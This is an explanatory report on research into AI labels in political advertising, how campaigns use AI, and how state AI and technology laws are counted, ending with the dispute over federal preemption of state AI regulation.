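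Brennen and his co-authors measured what viewers thought of a candidate, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether readers changed their minds about a policy. A reader can accept a good argument whoever wrote it, but a viewer who knows nothing else about a candidate may take a label as a clue to the candidate's honesty. The policy messages were also text, and "expert AI model" is far more flattering than "manipulated by technical means". It is quite possible for a label to reduce trust in a politician without making the ad's claim less persuasive, which would be a poor result for anyone who wants labels to protect voters from false claims.

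Studies disagree about whether AI labels make content seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that they do, but that their other effects are limited. It attributes the reduction partly to many people still being unfamiliar with generative AI. If so, the effect may shrink as they get used to it. The AAPC's study is consistent with this explanation, since viewers who knew more about technology were less likely to report a loss of trust.

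### The AI Political Archive

Brennen's center and CSMaP worked with the AAPC to build a public collection, the AI Political Archive. They wanted to find out how often real candidates use AI, which experiments with invented candidates can't show. The groups asked consultants to send in their own work and invited examples from the public. They hoped in particular to find ordinary uses in state and local races, since news stories mostly covered deepfakes of national politicians.

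Consultants sent the archive very little. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, suspect that the consultants did not want to admit to using a technology voters dislike. AAPC's *October 17 2024 Advocacy News* (2024) probably did not help, because it invited members to share an "AI success story" with the archive immediately after telling them that voters distrusted ads with AI labels.

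Meta and Google label some political ads that use AI and keep public libraries of political ads. But the labels were not in the metadata, the descriptive fields that come with each ad when a researcher downloads the collection. Research assistants at NYU therefore did most of the collecting, opening ads one at a time to look for a small gray line that read "digitally created".

Brennen's team collected 71 examples of AI in political advertising. Some were already famous, such as the robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Others were new to most people, including a video in which a congressional candidate used AI to insert different scenes and a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model. Three other trackers also had fewer than 100 examples. A Purdue University team that included posts by ordinary users had just under 500, going back to 2017.

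Brennen and colleagues used the low number to argue against two popular accounts of AI in the 2024 election. Beforehand, many commentators had predicted a flood of deepfakes on very little evidence. Afterward, some declared that AI had hardly mattered. The researchers agreed that the worst predictions had not come true and that most of what they saw was open propaganda or satire. But their search missed most AI content, so it could not show that such content was rare. Brennen was less cautious in the essay on the misinformation field that he and Sanderson published that August, where they were more willing to say what AI content had done in 2024.

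They proposed adding a yes-or-no field to the metadata of every political ad to show whether the advertiser had used AI to make or alter it. Platforms could add the field themselves, or states could require it. It would cost little and save a great deal of manual searching. But it would not catch advertisers who fail to declare their AI use, and they would have the same reason as before not to disclose it. The field also would not distinguish noise removal from a deepfake. It would cover only paid ads, leaving out the Biden robocall and the AI images that Donald Trump posted on social media.

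### AI in campaigns since 2024

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, used detection software rather than relying on disclosures. They listed 12,977 candidates from elections between 2023 and 2025 and examined the campaign websites, X posts and emails they could find. The software flagged 7.6 percent of nearly 30,000 text samples and 6.1 percent of about 104,500 images. AI use rose over the period, and challengers used it somewhat more than incumbents did. Only one website disclosed AI content, and the researchers found no disclosures in the 505 posts with flagged images that they checked by hand.

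The text figure is more reliable than the image figure, because independent tests have found that the text detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI. In a trial on 340 images, half of them AI-made, the image model wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of the total, or about one in ten of the real ones. That error rate is higher than the share of campaign images it flagged, so many of the 505 posts may have contained no AI material to disclose. Most state laws also cover only deceptive content, so much of the nondisclosure was probably legal.

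Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall link between state AI laws and how much candidates used AI. Federal candidates in states with such laws used it slightly less, but the researchers do not claim the laws were the reason. They did not analyze video, the format in which deepfakes cause the most concern.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counts ads made or enhanced with AI, mainly video. It knew of 33 in May 2026, with $19.7 million in spending. By September the total was at least 164 ads and almost $80 million, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Sixty-nine percent had no AI disclaimer. The project's staff still find these ads by following the news, searching for disclaimers and watching for signs of AI, and they say the total is certainly too low. One set of ads in the Texas Senate race showed a lifelike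 James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, proclaiming that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" in a speech that never took place, as PolitiFact reported.

Ads are also a small part of what campaigns do with AI. In AAPC's March 2026 survey of 213 consultants, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 59 percent said they used AI at least weekly, but only 15 percent named creative content as a valuable use, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

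The newer evidence fills part of the gap that the archive exposed. AI is now a regular part of American campaigning, and campaigns usually don't disclose it. But this evidence consists of counts of content and spending, which don't show whether AI changed the 2024 result. To determine that, researchers would need to know who saw the material and whether it affected how they voted or whether they voted at all.

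## Tracking state technology law and the dispute over federal preemption

State rules on AI labels are part of a much larger body of technology law that state legislatures have written while Congress has passed very little. Brennen has followed these laws since 2022, first advising legislators on their options and then counting and explaining the ones they passed. In 2025 he also joined the debate over whether Congress should stop states from passing them.

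### The guide for state lawmakers

Wendy Gooditis, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates, asked Perault and Brennen how to write better social media bills. Those conversations prompted *Understanding, Enforcement, and Investment*, the guide to regulating online content that UNC's Center on Technology Policy released at its launch in April 2022.

States had little room to regulate platforms. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. The First Amendment also limits what a government can make a platform publish or remove. Legislators in Ohio, Alabama and Tennessee had nevertheless introduced bills to stop companies from removing lawful posts. A federal court had blocked Florida's attempt to keep platforms from banning users.

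The guide made 13 recommendations in three groups, according to Axios' *States' next tech target* (2022). Some would help people understand how platforms moderate content, others would strengthen enforcement against harmful material, and the rest would put money into local news, public institutions and media literacy. Perault described the guide as a menu for legislators and state attorneys general. Some critics of the industry thought only a change to Section 230, a federal law that states can't change, would make a real difference.

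Brennen told UNC-Chapel Hill that states could address the "root causes" of hate speech, harassment and misinformation. That is a lot to expect from media literacy classes and help for local newspapers, but later events supported the guide's legal caution. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent disputes over Texas and Florida moderation laws back to the lower courts while affirming platforms' First Amendment rights, as Brennen explained to Brookings. States mostly avoided general laws on content moderation that year.

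### How the annual reports count laws

The center has surveyed the year's new state laws every December since 2022, first at UNC and then at NYU. Brennen and Perault's 2023 survey covered AI, privacy, child online safety, antitrust, content moderation and taxation. The 2024 edition added data centers and cryptocurrency. In each edition, the researchers also review court cases, predict what states will do next, and check the previous year's predictions.

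The totals include laws that do not restrict anyone. Brennen's examples of AI laws include budget bills that fund university programs or create a task force, and most of the data center laws in the 2025 edition extended tax incentives. The totals therefore measure how active legislatures were much better than they measure how heavily legislatures regulated.

States passed 238 technology laws in 2024, according to that year's report. All 46 states whose legislatures met enacted at least one. In 2025, Brennen and colleagues counted 345 laws in 48 states, an increase of 45 percent, and 159 of them dealt with AI. The 2024 report also gives a 163 percent rise over 2023, but that figure compares only the six topics that both editions covered.

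Brennen gave Brookings two reasons for this activity. The first is one-party control. In 2024, 40 states had trifectas, with one party holding the governorship and both legislative chambers. Those states enacted 89 percent of the laws, an average of roughly 5.3 per state, compared with 2.6 in the other states. The second reason is that states learned from privacy law that they could act when Congress did not. By January 2025, about 18 states had adopted some version of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never passed.

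The reports also describe four roles that states take on a given issue. A trailblazer regulates first, a barometer waits for guidance from the courts or the federal government, and a passenger follows other states or the federal government. The 2024 edition added the fourth role, the bulwark, a state that passes laws to protect its own policies from federal action. The same state can be a trailblazer on AI and a barometer on antitrust. For 2026, Brennen and his co-authors expected states to become mainly passengers or bulwarks as the Trump administration made its positions clearer.

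Other trackers' totals for AI laws vary widely. MultiState, a firm that follows legislation for clients, counted 144 for 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*, fairly close to the NYU center's 159. But the nonprofit Transparency Coalition (2025) counted 73, in 27 states, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only 20.

The totals differ mostly because the groups disagree on what counts as an AI bill. The Transparency Coalition followed nearly 600 bills and MultiState 1,208, and about 12 percent of each group's bills became law. MultiState's list includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees. The Future of Privacy Forum followed just 210 bills, chosen because they were the most likely to create direct obligations for companies. Dates explain little of the difference. The Transparency Coalition stopped counting in late October,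 but few legislatures were still passing AI laws by then, and MultiState added only eight to its total after late November.

MultiState also sorted its 144 laws by what they do. Sixty-seven restrict deepfakes, 27 impose no requirements and 22 apply only to government bodies. The remaining 28 place specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and most of those cover a single industry or use, such as health insurance or food delivery. A business owner who hears that states passed 159 AI laws in a year could easily overestimate how many apply to the business.

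### Did federal pressure reduce the number of states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a task force to challenge laws in court if they were not "minimally burdensome", and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one depends on lawsuits and the threat to funding.

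Six months later, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI anyway. The count by Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, suggests a slightly slower pace, with 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell much more, from 39 to 29, so the average rose from about 3.1 laws per enacting state to about 3.8. The active states may have been doing more than before, or the ones that dropped out may have been those that usually pass only one or two AI laws.

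Brennen suggested that federal pressure may have kept some states from acting, and looked for signs of it. If the order had mainly discouraged Trump's own party, Republican-led states should have held back more than Democratic ones. About 61 percent of Republican trifectas had enacted AI laws, compared with 69 percent of Democratic ones. A simpler explanation for that small gap is that three Republican trifectas, Texas, North Dakota and Montana, hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Without them, the Republican figure rises to about 70 percent.

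The threat to broadband money should have mattered most to the states with the most to lose. States with new AI laws had an average of $742.2 million in this funding, compared with $920.9 million for states without them, which fits the theory. Brennen noted that the averages would move much closer together once California passed an AI law, as expected. He gave the new averages as $873.7 million for states with AI laws and $779.6 million for the rest, but he appears to have switched them. Moving California into the first group produces these figures only if the states with AI laws have the lower average, so the gap shrinks by about half and does not reverse. Texas, which has the largest allocation in the country, probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

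The legislative calendar also accounts for up to four of the ten missing states. A better comparison is 2024, another even-numbered year, when 41 states enacted AI laws over the full twelve months. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law in July 2026 were still in session. If all ten acted, the total would reach 39, and federal pressure would explain very little of the drop. If only a few did, the drop would be harder to attribute to the calendar. The center published its last two annual reports on December 12, 2024, and December 11, 2025, according to its publication list at CSMaP. The 2026 edition, which should provide the final count, had not appeared by December 5.

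Brennen also thought the order might have influenced which laws states passed. The order said the federal government should leave some kinds of state law alone, including those on child safety and data center infrastructure, and states were very active on both. He acknowledged that both subjects would probably have attracted a lot of attention without the order.

### Chatbots, data centers and frontier models

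Companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a continuing personal relationship with the user, were the busiest area of state AI law in the first half of 2026, as the center had predicted. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills and enacted 14. Most build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025, which require warnings that the chatbot is not human and steps to deal with risks such as self-harm. Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strict age checks and parental oversight. The center had written about age checks in September 2025 in *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*.

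Eight of the states that enacted chatbot laws were Republican trifectas and six were Democratic. In its December 2025 report, the center had expected the divide between red and blue states to deepen, which was wrong at least about the subjects they chose to regulate. But cooperation on individual bills did not grow. Thirty-one percent of the new AI laws had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32 percent in 2025. The four roles are also hard to test, because a Republican-led state that regulates chatbots for children might be ignoring the White House, or it might be a passenger using the order's exception for child safety.

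In July, California was still considering a bill that would require companies to assess a chatbot's risks before release. Brennen said the requirement would significantly extend existing law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation in September that requires developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). New York went further in October. From January 1, a companion chatbot there may not tell a child that it has emotions, use flattery or encourage secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that some of the law's broad or undefined terms could make it hard to tell ordinary conversation from prohibited behavior.

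State action on data centers surprised Brennen more. For about 15 years states had done little except offer them tax breaks. In January 2025 he expected states to start asking for energy or environmental audits, and thought "really hardline action" unlikely. Several audit bills failed that year, but by July 2026 states had enacted 28 data center laws, many of them giving states more control over construction and operation. Oklahoma required electric companies to create special rates so that very large customers pay the costs they cause. Idaho limited the water sources data centers can use for cooling, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Legislators in Maine and New York passed temporary bans on data center construction. Maine's was vetoed, and as of July Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided whether to sign New York's.

 

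Some of this power rests with public utility commissions, the subject of the center's November 2025 piece *The Hidden Regulators*. Alabama, for example, gave its Public Service Commission the job of reviewing contracts with very large electricity users.

Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which aim to stop AI from treating people unfairly in important decisions, almost disappeared by contrast. Colorado passed the first in 2024, and Brennen expected similar bills elsewhere. Legislators introduced dozens in 2025, but every one failed, which the center called one of the year's most surprising developments. Colorado delayed its own law and then cut it back sharply in 2026. The center partly blamed the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs, but the trouble was not all federal. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) notes that the Colorado law's original sponsor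 had also proposed reducing its demands on businesses. States have since preferred rules for particular uses. At least six new laws in 2026 restrict health insurers' use of AI, and Connecticut and Nebraska regulated prices that AI adjusts automatically.

Regulation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, has moved slowly and only in Democratic-led states. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. Brennen expected Illinois to follow with a law that also requires yearly outside audits, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that it did. Connecticut adopted only one part of this approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

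### Who should regulate AI?

In *U.S. States Will Dominate Tech Policy This Year and Next*, published by Tech Policy Press in January 2023, Perault and Brennen predicted that "for better or worse" states would write the rules for technology companies. Two years later, they were on opposite sides of a proposal to stop states from writing rules for AI.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, old or new, for ten years. Brennen and Sanderson (2025) argued against it in *A Dangerous Plan to 'Win' the AI Race is Circulating*, published in The Washington Post. They objected mainly that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them. They also argued that states test ideas that Congress can later use. For instance, dozens of states had debated and passed laws on intimate images shared without consent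 before Congress passed the Take It Down Act on the same subject.

They conceded that many state proposals were misguided, that some would probably hurt innovation, and that companies find one set of rules easier to follow than dozens. They did not want to leave regulation to the states alone. Their point about testing ideas would be stronger with evidence on which state laws had worked. By counting laws, the center's annual reports can show that an idea spread from state to state, but not whether it helped anyone.

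The Senate rejected the moratorium, but its supporters kept trying to pass it. A House Republican leader suggested adding it to the annual defense bill that November, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), and Republican state leaders as well as Democrats opposed it. Trump's executive order followed in December. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI rules (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026).

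Perault, by then at Andreessen Horowitz, supported the moratorium. He made the case for federal control with his colleague Jai Ramaswamy and the law scholar Kevin Frazier in the firm's *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded conversation from late 2025. They want states to police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and to decide how doctors and schools use it, and they want Congress to set any rules on how companies build models. Frazier compared this to car regulation, saying that California can set its own speed limits but would cause chaos if it redesigned every engine.

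The argument is strongest for training. Training a large model takes months and costs a great deal, so a company can't realistically make a separate version for every state. If California dictates how to train a model, people in Montana get the California version, though they can't vote there. Perault added that several California bills weren't limited to companies, users or effects in that state. He also worried about startups, which often have no legal team to work out what they can offer in each state. His firm invests in such companies and would benefit from lighter rules, but that doesn't undermine the point about training.

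Perault and his colleagues also made a constitutional argument. Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states, even when Congress has not legislated on the subject. Perault relied on a test of whether a law's burdens outside the state substantially outweigh its local benefits. Frazier admitted that the case law is unclear, and on one reading of the Constitution states may regulate interstate commerce until Congress acts.

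The case for federal control is much stronger for some state laws than for others. The California and Illinois frontier laws require large developers to publish plans, report risks or undergo audits. A company can meet these requirements in several states with the same model, and the laws do not cover small startups. New York's chatbot law is harder to classify. It deals with how a product treats children in New York, which suggests that it regulates use, but a developer may have to change the chatbot's design to comply. Most state AI laws do not raise this problem. Frazier himself thought the vast majority of the roughly 1,100 bills before legislatures in 2025 were narrow and dealt with local concerns. That makes a broad moratorium hard to justify on the group's own reasoning, although Ramaswamy said critics had misunderstood the proposal and that it left states a role.

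Both sides of the preemption dispute can cite state privacy law. Many states copied one model bill, and in early 2025 Brennen described this as essentially creating a national standard without Congress. Large technology companies had championed the bill, partly because it did not let individuals sue them. By the end of the year, states had amended their privacy laws in different ways, and the center was calling state privacy law "increasingly fragmented".

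Perault and Brennen still agree on much. In their 2023 work on political ads, they urged lawmakers to regulate harms rather than the technology behind them, and both accept that some questions need national rules. A federal law on model development that left states free to punish harmful uses might satisfy much of what each has asked for. They disagree about what should happen until such a law exists. Perault argues that Congress's failure to act gives states no more authority, while Brennen and Sanderson see that failure as the reason to leave state laws in force.
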